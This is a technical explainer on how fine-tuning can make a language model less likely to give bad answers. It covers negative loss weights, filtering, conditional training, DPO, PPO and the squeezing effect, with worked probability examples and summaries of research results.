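# Training a language model away from bad outputs: loss weighting, direct preference optimisation and PPO

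## What it means to train a model away from an output

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one task or style. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the ordinary form, every example is an answer the developer wants to see more often. Developers also collect answers they want to see less often, such as those with invented facts, broken formatting or a rude tone. Methods that can use these answers include losses with a sign or a bound for each example; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

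Users of OpenAI's developer forum have asked for years how to train a model away from bad outputs. In a 2023 thread, *Fine tuning using negative examples?*, a developer wanted to feed a growing list of faulty outputs to GPT-3.5 and ended by marking the idea "conclusively impossible" for the moment. In an August 2024 thread, *Fine-tuning with negative samples, possible?*, a user asked how to give a model negative feedback "without complex RL approach" (RL is reinforcement learning). Someone replied that OpenAI's training files already had a field called "weight", and that a value of -1 could mark a bad answer, though the service did not yet allow it. The service still accepts only 0 and 1, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, and 0 turns off training on a message. OpenAI is also closing the service, and from January 6, 2027, even active existing customers will be unable to create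 new fine-tuning jobs. Anyone who wants to use a weight of -1 therefore needs their own training code.

A negative weight can make training raise the loss. The person who asked doubted this because the weight looked to them like a learning rate, a number between 0 and 1.

### Logits, softmax and log probability

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

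$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and the vocabulary has only three words, with logits of 2 for "blue", 1 for "grey" and 0 for "green". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Because the probabilities must sum to one, lowering one word's probability raises that of at least one other.

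A language model generates an answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the probability of the whole answer as the product of these token probabilities. Answers can have hundreds of tokens, and multiplying that many small numbers is awkward, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 has probability 0.04 and log probability −0.69 − 0.22 − 2.30, or about −3.22.

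A log probability has a maximum of 0 but no minimum. Halving a probability always subtracts 0.69 from its logarithm, whether the probability drops from one half to one quarter or from one in a million to one in two million. A loss that decreases as an answer's log probability falls can therefore keep decreasing long after the answer has become too rare for any user to see.

### The SFT loss and its reversal

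SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a given answer is simply its log probability with the sign changed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The prompt is $x$, the answer's tokens are $y_t$, and the model's parameters are $\theta$. The model is also called the policy, $\pi_\theta$, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses outputs. A gradient step works out how the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

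For one target token, the slope of this loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that logit's token, minus 1 if that token is the target. If we treat the three logits above as the parameters and train on "blue" for one step with a learning rate of 1, the logit of "blue" rises by 1 − 0.665 = 0.335, while those of "grey" and "green" fall by 0.245 and 0.090. The new probabilities of "blue", "grey" and "green" are 77.3%, 15.9% and 6.8%.

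If we now use "green" as the example and multiply its loss by a weight of −1, the step reverses. The logit of "green" falls by 0.910, the other two rise by 0.665 and 0.245, and the probabilities become 78.8%, 19.0% and 2.2%. This is a negative update, a training step that lowers the probability of a given output. Like a learning rate, a weight scales the size of the step, but a negative weight also reverses its direction.

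"Grey" also lost probability, although the example didn't mark it as bad. The outcome was good because "blue" was both the right answer and the model's most probable one. If the most probable answer had been a second bad one, the same step would have strengthened that instead, because a bad example contains no information about what should replace it.

The toy calculation also simplifies by adjusting each logit independently. A real model computes its logits from parameters that it uses for all text, so a training step against one answer to one prompt also shifts its answers to other prompts. A few hundred examples can therefore change a model's general behaviour, but they can also damage abilities that none of the examples covered.

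### What counts as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the training file doesn't need to contain answers. The model produces them, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a full pipeline of this kind, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

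The training had three stages, and about 40 contractors supplied the human judgement. The first stage was SFT, on about 13,000 prompts with human demonstrations. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to give the preferred answer of each pair the higher score. The third stage was PPO, on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and PPO adjusted the policy. A value function, often called a critic, estimated how much reward to expect. The advantage is the actual reward minus the expected reward, and an output with a negative advantage becomes less likely. The team was running four networks by this stage, the policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reward model and the critic, so the forum's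 description, "complex", is fair.

Some pipelines have fewer parts. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the developer supplies a grader that gives each answer a numerical score. The grader can be as simple as a check for a matching string. The platform samples several answers per prompt, grades them, updates the model and repeats. Some algorithms omit the critic. All of these pipelines still have a source of reward, a loop that samples new answers from the model during training, and a policy update based on the scores.

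"Without reinforcement learning" then means that training uses stored answers, as SFT does, and doesn't generate and score new ones along the way. PPO does generate and score new answers during training, so it is reinforcement learning. The forum questioner grouped DPO and PPO together as methods that change the loss. Both do, but their training procedures are very different.

Sources classify DPO differently. Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*, lecture slides from Boston University, list it among the methods based on reinforcement learning, whereas Hugging Face's *TRL*, the documentation of a widely used open-source training library, groups it with SFT under "offline methods". Both classifications are defensible, because DPO's derivation starts from a reinforcement learning objective but its standard form runs on a fixed file of pairs. For someone deciding what to build, it is more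 useful to classify methods by what has to run during training, and by that criterion standard DPO is not reinforcement learning. The same library also has an online version of DPO that takes only prompts and generates its own answers, which does count as reinforcement learning by that criterion.

The sampling loop also determines whether the model learns from on-policy or off-policy data. Strictly speaking, on-policy data are answers sampled from the current model, and off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as a person, another model or an older version of the same model. The RLHF Book notes that people who work on preference tuning often use "on-policy" more loosely, for anything generated by the same edition of the model, such as answers from the checkpoint where preference training started.

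Whether data is on-policy in the strict sense, meaning sampled from the current model, matters more for bad answers than for good ones. A log of last spring's complaints is off-policy, and the current model may no longer make some of those mistakes. Lowering the probability of an answer that the model gives once in a million times helps users very little, but it changes parameters that the model uses for other answers.

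### The reference model and KL divergence

Most of these methods need some measure of how far training has moved the model. The usual yardstick is a reference model, a frozen copy from before the training in question. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Let $P$ be the three-word model after the negative update (78.8%, 19.0%, 2.2%) and $Q$ the reference from before it (66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0%). The divergence is 0.054 in this order and 0.076 in the opposite order, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The order matters when training removes an output. Suppose training eliminated "green" entirely and divided its 9% in proportion between the other two words. The divergence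 would be 0.094 with the policy first, but infinite with the reference first.

Reinforcement learning pipelines usually put the policy first in the KL divergence. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture from the course that accompanies the textbook, gives the standard form, in which the reward for an answer is the reward model's score minus a coefficient times the KL divergence from the reference. To estimate the divergence, one samples answers from the policy and subtracts each answer's log probability under the reference from its log probability under the policy. This penalty is large for outputs that the reference would almost never produce and fairly small for dropping a bad one, which is convenient when the aim is to remove bad outputs. SFT uses the other order. Lambert shows that minimising its loss is the same as minimising the divergence with the training data's distribution first,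 so the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer in the training data approaches zero.

Reinforcement learning often includes the penalty but does not require it. Several recipes from 2026, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out, and Lambert reports that attention has shifted to how far the policy being trained drifts from the slightly older copy that generated its samples. The reference model remains central outside reinforcement learning, because DPO builds it into the loss.

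### What a developer may have on file

The available methods depend first on the form of the feedback. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the same library, sorts training data by the columns each method expects. Stored feedback about bad answers comes in three kinds.

- Bad answers alone: "green", with nothing to set against it. Losses with a negative weight accept these, as do penalties that level off once the answer has become unlikely.
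- Answers marked good or bad: "blue" with a tick, "green" with a cross, and no requirement that the two share a prompt. Signed weights accept these, and so does Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a yes-or-no label for each answer.
- Chosen and rejected pairs: "blue" preferred to "green" as answers to the same prompt. DPO requires this form, and so does the usual training of a reward model for PPO.

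The divisions between these methods are not entirely strict. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the data should in theory include at least one good and one bad answer, but some users have run KTO successfully on rejected answers alone, and the guide advises them to keep the learning rate conservative. Developers can also easily convert pairs into marked answers by splitting each pair in two. Hugging Face offers no conversion the other way, since a bad answer in a marked set may have no good partner. Developers then have to write a good answer or sample one from a model, and for many that will be the main work in moving from a set of complaints to DPO.

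A preference pair is also weaker evidence against an answer than a cross is. In the sample data from OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives the day's high and low, and the non-preferred one says that it is not particularly cold. The second answer is harmless, but a method that learns from comparisons cannot distinguish it from an answer that should never appear.

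PPO uses none of the three kinds directly. It needs prompts and a scorer, and stored bad answers influence training through the scorer, for instance as the rejected answers in the pairs used to train the reward model.

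## What supervised fine-tuning does with bad answers

SFT raises the probability of the answers in its training file, which can make bad answers less likely. In the three-word example, one step on "blue" lowered the probability of both "grey" and "green". With whole answers, training on a good answer may not make a bad one less likely, because good and bad answers to the same prompt often share most of their words.

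Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long they have to return a jacket. The right answer is "You have 30 days" and the wrong one is "You have 90 days". Before training, the model opens with "You have" 10% of the time and otherwise rambles. After that opening, it continues with "30" 60% of the time and "90" 30% of the time, so it gives the right answer 6% of the time and the wrong one 3%. Fine-tuning on good answers in this style might raise the opening to 50% and "30" to 80%, and cut "90" to 15%. The model would then give the right answer 40% of the time and the wrong one 7.5%. Both become more likely because the model rambles less. The ratio of right to wrong answers improves from 2 to 1 to more than 5 to 1, but customers get the wrong answer two and a half times as often as before.

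### Measurements of the effect

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed this in a real model. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of paired assistant answers in which people marked the better one. During training, the log probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the chosen ones, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the chosen ones. The paper proposes a loss with an added penalty for the rejected answer.

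Hong and colleagues give two reasons. First, fine-tuning moves the model towards a domain, here dialogue, and the rejected replies belong to that domain as much as the chosen ones do. Second, the cross-entropy loss contains only the log probability of the target tokens, so no term in it penalises a rejected reply. The second reason needs qualifying, because the softmax does lower the probability of tokens that compete with the target, which is how "90" fell from 30% to 15%. But this happens only at positions along the good answer. Once a bad answer diverges from the good one, its remaining tokens follow text that isn't in the training file, so nothing directly lowers their probability.

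This was a pilot experiment with one small model and one dataset. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, later found a milder version of the effect in a larger model. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more likely, while the most likely wrong answer to each question became only slightly less likely. These answers are a few words long (for "Which substance is a compound?", "table salt" is right and "salt water" is wrong), so there was less shared wording for the training to make more likely.

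The length of training also matters. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on preferred answers and tracked the probabilities of other answers. Rephrasings of a training answer became more probable at first and less probable later, while ungrammatical strings became steadily less probable. Ren attributes this to two opposing effects. A training step on one answer raises the probability of similar answers because they depend on some of the same parameters, but it also lowers the probability of all other answers because probabilities must sum to one. As the model becomes confident in the training answer, the gradient shrinks and the first effect becomes too weak to offset the second.

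A short run may therefore stop while the bad answers are still becoming more likely. Running for longer is not a safe fix, because Ren also found that the model kept becoming more likely to answer a prompt with good answers to *other* training prompts. Ren hypothesises that models invent some facts this way, by reusing a phrase that was correct elsewhere. A developer with a file of bad answers can at least compute their log probabilities at each checkpoint, which needs no extra training.

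### Keeping only the good answers

The simplest way to handle bad answers is to leave them out of the training data. Filtering removes them from an existing dataset. In rejection sampling, the developer samples several answers to each prompt from the model, checks them, and runs SFT on the ones that pass. Repeating this with the updated model comes close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The reward is never negative, so a failed answer affects the model only by being absent from the training data.

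Rejection sampling yields no training data for prompts where every sample fails. *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in collecting training data with GPT-3.5. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the first round solved 41% of the questions, the second added 8% and the third 4%. The paper estimates that even an unlimited budget would probably not take the total past 60%. The remaining questions would be left out of the training set, although they are the ones on which a model most needs improvement.

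Filtering out bad text also discards whatever else the model could have learned from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, aiming to avoid toxic language, personal information or badly styled Python code. Dropping the documents with the worst scores was one of the most effective ways to prevent bad output, but on two of the three tasks it also reduced general capability more than any other method they tried.

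### Rewriting the bad answer

Another option is to correct the bad answer and train on the correction. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes this as a common strategy for wrong reasoning, usually with a stronger model as the teacher. Changing "You have 90 days" to "You have 30 days" turns the example into an ordinary good one.

Training on a rewritten answer is more likely to lower the probability of the original if the wording they share was already likely. In the jacket example, the wrong answer became more likely because the shared opening "You have" started with a low probability, which training raised substantially. If the model had already opened that way every time, the same training would have cut the probability of the wrong answer from 30% to 15%. Rewriting should therefore work best when the current model makes the mistake often and the rewrite changes only the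 part that is wrong.

As with turning complaints into DPO pairs, the main work is supplying the right answer, and a teacher model may share the pupil's mistake.

### Labelling answers as good or bad

Conditional training keeps the bad answers and marks them as bad. The developer puts a quality marker $c$, either "good" or "bad", in front of each training answer and minimises the usual loss on all of them:

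$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

When the model is deployed, the developer always supplies the "good" marker. Training still raises the probability of the bad answers, but mainly when the "bad" marker is present, and users are not supposed to be able to supply that marker.

Korbak and colleagues put a marker, chosen by an automatic scorer, before each sentence or line of code, a method called conditional training. The average toxicity score of the model's output was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Unlike filtering, conditional training did little harm to general ability. These models were slightly better than the standard ones at predicting a passage's last word, but worse at writing working code.

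Those models had the markers throughout their training, which a developer fine-tuning an existing model cannot arrange. To test a more realistic case, Korbak and colleagues took partly trained standard models and introduced the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of the data. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. Even a tenth is far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% of the training budget used in the fine-tuning runs they cite for comparison, so a few hundred labelled complaints would probably have less effect.

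The markers also gave limited protection against deliberate attack. The researchers had another model write prompts meant to draw out bad text, and over ten rounds the outputs kept getting worse with no clear plateau. On personal information, the model trained with markers throughout took ten rounds to get as bad as a fine-tuned one was after one round. Conditional training teaches a model to write bad text and relies on a marker to prevent it, which may explain some of the decline but not all of it, because models trained on filtered data also got worse under attack.

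Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to agents, which are models that solve a task in several steps with tools such as a calculator. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 7B on GPT-3.5's attempts at school maths problems, using plain sentences as markers. The sentence after each question asked for a correct solution if the attempt had succeeded and an incorrect one if it had failed. At test time they always asked for a correct solution.

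Average accuracy on four maths tests was 51.0% after training on successes alone and 55.9% with the labelled failures added. A control that added the failures without labels, as if they were good answers, scored 54.9%. So 3.9 of the 4.9 points came from having more examples and 1.0 came from the labels. The labels helped more on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy was 55.4% with successes alone, 62.4% with unlabelled failures and 65.8% with labelled ones.

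Unlabelled failures probably help because GPT-3.5, which produced them, was stronger than the model being trained, and its failed attempts still show how to break up a problem and call a calculator. Not every set of failures will help. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier team found that failed attempts did harm, and they attribute the difference to the quantity and quality of the failures.

### Training on wrong reasoning as if it were right

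In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) went further and trained some models only on failures. They had Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning on maths problems and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They labelled each reasoning trace right if its final answer matched the answer key and wrong otherwise. They then fine-tuned several models on right traces, wrong traces or an equal mixture. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average scores after training on maths traces.

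| Training data | Maths | General reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| Right traces only | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Wrong traces only | 53.5 | 66.2 | 55.4 |
| Both, equal weights | 52.7 | 65.6 | 55.2 |
| Both, GLOW weights | 55.2 | 67.3 | 55.9 |

Training on wrong traces gave maths scores as good as training on right ones, and general reasoning scores almost 15 points higher. The pattern was weaker when the training traces came from MMLU. The 7B model again did better on maths after training on wrong traces (54.1 against 50.4), but the 14B model did slightly worse. On general reasoning itself, right traces gave higher scores at all four Qwen sizes.

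The last row uses gain-based loss weighting (GLOW), the paper's own method, and it is the source of the headline result: a 5.51% gain over right-only training on subjects outside the training data, for Qwen2.5-7B. That figure comes from right and wrong traces together. GLOW gives each trace a weight that depends on how much its loss fell between one pass through the data and the next:

$$w_i^{(t)} = \alpha\left(1 - \sigma\left(\beta\,(\ell_i^{(t-1)} - \ell_i^{(t)})\right)\right)$$

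Here $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the loss of trace $i$ in pass $t$, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$, a trace whose loss fell by 0.2 gets a weight of 0.08, and one whose loss fell by only 0.02 gets 0.44. Training therefore concentrates on the traces that the model learns most slowly. Early in training these were mostly wrong traces, although the formula doesn't use the labels. As the table shows, most of the gain on general reasoning appeared even with equal weights, and came from keeping the wrong traces.

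Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to sound reasoning within the wrong traces. In one example, the model has to work out a car's average speed from a graph. It takes each square to be worth 40 miles when the labels imply 20, which doubles its distances and final speed. But its method is sound, as it reads off the total distance, divides by five hours and checks the result. The researchers also argue that mistakes are more varied than successes, so the model can't fit them as quickly and is less likely to overfit to a narrow template. Models trained on wrong traces spread their probability over more possible next words while reasoning and used words like "wait" and "but" more often, which the researchers interpret as a sign of broader exploration.

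A more mundane explanation is that many of the "wrong" traces may not have been wrong. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort these traces by type of error, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 maths traces under "evaluation system", the category for cases where the answer key was wrong or the grading software misread a correct answer. If Gemini's labels are reliable, about 71% of the "wrong" maths traces were not shown to be wrong. The share was 23% for MMLU, where wrong traces also had a smaller advantage. The result is still a good reason to be careful about discarding data, but it is much weaker evidence that models learn from mistakes.

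GLOW does not give negative feedback. Its weights lie between 0 and $\alpha$, so every update raises the probability of the trace it is based on, including the step where the reasoning went wrong. This can help when the trace is long, mostly sound and written by a capable model, and the developer wants better reasoning in general. But a rude reply to a customer has no sound intermediate steps to learn from. Training on such replies with GLOW would make the model ruder, and the replies it was slowest to learn would get the most weight.

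## Weighting each example's loss, including negative weights

GLOW's weights are never negative, but developers with their own training code can give each example any weight they like. The loss for the whole file is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the log probability of its whole answer. Ordinary SFT sets every weight to 1.

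A weight between 0 and 1 pushes the model in the same direction as SFT, but less strongly. It suits an answer that is decent but flawed, or one from a source that the developer only partly trusts. Any positive weight raises the answer's probability, so a smaller weight is unsuitable for an answer that the model should stop giving.

A weight of 0 masks the example, so it contributes no gradient, whether its answer is "The sky is green" or "The sky is blue". If the example contains only one answer, masking it is the same as deleting the example from the training file. Training on other examples can still raise or lower that answer's probability. In a longer conversation, the masked message stays in the text that the model reads, so the model can learn how to continue after a bad reply without learning to write one.

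A negative weight reverses the direction of the step, as in the "green" example. This is gradient ascent on the loss that SFT minimises.

The size of a weight matters mainly relative to the other weights in the file, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales gradients by their recent size. If a file contains only examples of bad outputs, giving them all a weight of −0.1 will train the model almost identically to giving them all −1. Lowering the learning rate is the better way to weaken the training.

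### Positive weights as a form of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)]$, where the answers come from the current policy. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain why SFT on stored answers partly achieves the same thing. Suppose the answers came from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The expected reward is then an average over the stored answers, provided each one is multiplied by the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ to correct for how much more or less often the current policy would give it:

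$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho(y)\, R(y)]$$

Any positive number $\rho$ satisfies $\rho \ge 1 + \log \rho$. Multiplying both sides by a positive reward and collecting the terms that don't depend on $\theta$ gives

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[R(y) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + \text{constant}$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the weighted loss, with the reward as the weight. If the reward is 1 for answers that pass a check and 0 for the rest, training reduces to SFT on filtered data. If the reward is a graded score, training becomes SFT with each answer weighted in proportion to its quality. Sampling the better answers more often has the same effect.

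The two sides are equal when the policy matches the reference model, and the gap widens as training moves the policy away. Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with a choice between a left lever that pays out half the time and a right lever that always does. If the stored data come from a player who pulled each lever equally often, a third of the successes are left pulls. SFT on those successes trains the policy to pull left a third of the time, although it should never do so. Sampling from the new policy and filtering again cuts the share to a fifth, and another round cuts it to a ninth. A single pass over a fixed file doesn't include these further rounds, so a mediocre answer that sometimes passes the check will survive.

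Qin and Springenberg's remedy, importance-weighted SFT, gives more weight to examples that a recent copy of the policy finds more likely than the reference model does, and clips the weights to avoid extreme values. A model trained this way scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the method beat ordinary SFT on the same data. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) later used it as a baseline and found that it behaved similarly to the paper's own method during training but ended with lower scores. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same kind of weighting and keeps the model close to the base model for stability.

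Even ordinary SFT weights its examples implicitly. The gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so SFT weights the gradient of each answer's probability by $1/\pi$, which is larger for less likely answers. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) attributes SFT's weakness on unfamiliar problems to this factor. The paper's method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by that token's current probability.

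*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared DFT with SFT on small models trained for mathematics. DFT had the higher average accuracy in all seven combinations of model and training set. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on the MATH dataset, for example, scored 33.1% with DFT and 24.3% with SFT. DFT's advantage was less consistent when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. By that measure, the 7B model scored 51.1% with DFT and 54.8% with SFT.

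The argument that links weighted SFT to reinforcement learning does not extend to negative weights. Qin and Springenberg assume strictly positive rewards, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For a bad answer, the weighted log probability is therefore an upper bound on the answer's share of the expected reward, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee any improvement in the quantity it bounds. With a reward of −1, a bad answer lowers the policy's expected reward by exactly the answer's probability, so removing it altogether gains at most that much. The weighted loss, however, can fall without limit as that probability approaches zero.

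### One step with a weight of −1

The log probability of a target token $y$ is its logit minus a term that all the logits share:

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its slope is $1 - p_y$ with respect to the target's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$. With a weight of −1 the loss is $\log p_y$ itself, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ makes these changes:

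$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - \eta(1 - p_y), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + \eta\, p_j$$

The target's logit falls by one minus its probability, and every other logit rises by its own probability, so the changes sum to zero. The target's logit falls more when the target is less likely, and the most likely other token gets the largest rise.

Suppose four possible next tokens, A, B, C and D, have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. A step of size 1 against D changes their logits by +0.60, +0.25, +0.10 and −0.95. Each change multiplies the token's unscaled probability by the exponential of that change, here 1.82, 1.28, 1.11 and 0.39. This gives 1.093, 0.321, 0.111 and 0.019, which are divided by their sum, 1.544, to get the new probabilities. B's probability falls from 25% to about 21% even though its logit rose, because its multiplier of 1.28 is smaller than 1.544.

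| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| One step against D | 70.8% | 20.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Five steps against D | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.001% |
| One step against A | 45.4% | 36.2% | 12.5% | 5.9% |

A step against A instead lowers A's logit by 0.40 and raises the others by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The unscaled values now sum to 0.886, less than 1, so the other three tokens all gain probability.

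### The squeezing effect

The step against D lowered D's probability by 3.7 percentage points. B and C together lost 7.1 points, although the example didn't mark them as bad, and A gained all 10.8. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. When training pushes down an output that was already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the output that was already most likely.

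For small steps there is a simple test for which bystanders gain. A token's log probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by probability. Working this out for a step against $y$, another token $j$ gains only if

$$p_j > \sum_i p_i^2 - p_y$$

In the example, the squares sum to 0.435. When training pushes down D, the threshold is 0.385, and only A exceeds it. When training pushes down A, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains probability. The sum of squares is large when a few tokens hold most of the probability, as they usually do in a trained language model, and subtracting a small $p_y$ hardly lowers it. The other tokens therefore fare worst when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens and very little on the target.

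For a simple classifier with a softmax output, Ren and Sutherland prove that the target always loses probability and that the most likely of the other outputs always gains some. They describe the other effects as trends, which they demonstrate with a single negative step on a classifier with 50 classes.

When all the classes started at about 2%, pushing one down spread its lost probability evenly over the others. The results differed when the classifier started with a more realistic distribution, concentrated on classes 5 to 11. Pushing down the most likely class, 11, mostly raised other likely classes (6, 9 and 10) and left the rest almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of roughly one in 100,000, sharply raised class 11 and heavily lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was stronger with 1,000 classes, and language models choose among tens of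 thousands of tokens.

A step size of 1 is large. But in Ren and Sutherland's classifier, the effective step size is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector that the network computes from the input, so it can be larger than the learning rate. Small steps also accumulate, as the five-step row of the table shows.

### Measurements in language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the same effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs with DPO, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The pairs were off-policy, so the models would rarely have written either answer. During training, they tracked the log probabilities of both answers and of other texts, including paraphrases.

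Almost everything they tracked became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the chosen answers. Under DPO, this total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data, while SFT raised the log probability of the answers it was training on from −130 to −90. DPO thus raised the log probability of the tokens the model already ranked first by more than SFT raised that of its own targets.

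Those first choices may not be good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration helps explain why models repeat phrases after long preference training. Penalising rare bad answers may therefore make a model more confident and more repetitive without improving its answers.

They also tested the explanation by making the rejected answers more likely before DPO, so that pushing them down would squeeze less. To do this, they first ran SFT on Qwen1.5-1.8B with both the chosen and the rejected answers. Immediately after SFT, this model was slightly worse than one trained on chosen answers alone, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO on each, it won 69% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. The model's first choices also gained less probability than in the ordinary run, as the explanation predicts. However, the extra SFT exposed the model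 to twice as many answers, which could also have contributed to the better results.

Raising a bad answer's probability in order to lower it again is roundabout. Using bad answers that the current model often gives should avoid much of the same problem, because they start out likely. A complaint's log probability before training shows whether it is likely enough to use. If the model has almost stopped giving an answer, a weight of 0 is probably better than a negative one.

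These language-model results come from DPO, so they are indirect evidence about a plain negative weight. DPO also raises the probability of the good answer, and its updates shrink as the model learns to separate the pair. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, argues that the updates often don't shrink enough when the model already gives the rejected answer a low probability, and attributes the squeezing effect to these oversized updates. A plain weight of −1 doesn't shrink the updates in this way, so it should produce a stronger squeezing effect.

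### Why the loss has no lower bound

The ordinary SFT loss cannot go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the loss approaches that limit. When a good token's probability reaches 99%, a gradient step of size 1 raises its logit by only 0.01. With a negative weight, the gradient lowering a bad token's logit instead grows towards its maximum as the token's probability approaches zero, and stays near that maximum.

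In the five steps against D, the log probability of D fell from −3.0 to −11.4. By the end, each further step would lower it by almost 2, because D's logit falls by about 1 and A's rises by about 1. A user would then see D only about once in 90,000 answers, but the loss would keep improving at a steady rate until the developer ended the run or reduced the learning rate to zero.

Liu and colleagues prove the general result for what they call the naive signed-weighted loss. With any negative weight, as the bad answer's probability tends to zero, the loss tends to minus infinity and its gradient with respect to that probability tends to infinity, which they call a gradient explosion. That description is a little misleading for a single token, because each step changes the token's logit by at most the step size times the magnitude of the weight. The more practical danger is that the updates don't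 shrink as the bad answer becomes less likely, and they change parameters that the model also uses for every other answer.

Adding good examples does not remove the danger, because the total loss can fall even as the good examples become less likely. Suppose a file has one good answer with a weight of +1 and one bad answer with a weight of −1. Halving the bad answer's probability lowers the loss by 0.69, even if that probability was already one in a million. If the same update cuts the good answer's probability from 50% to 26%, the loss rises by only 0.65, so the total still falls. Users would then get the good answer about half as often, and would not notice the reduction in bad ones. Expected reward would fall sharply, because it depends on probabilities rather than log probabilities.

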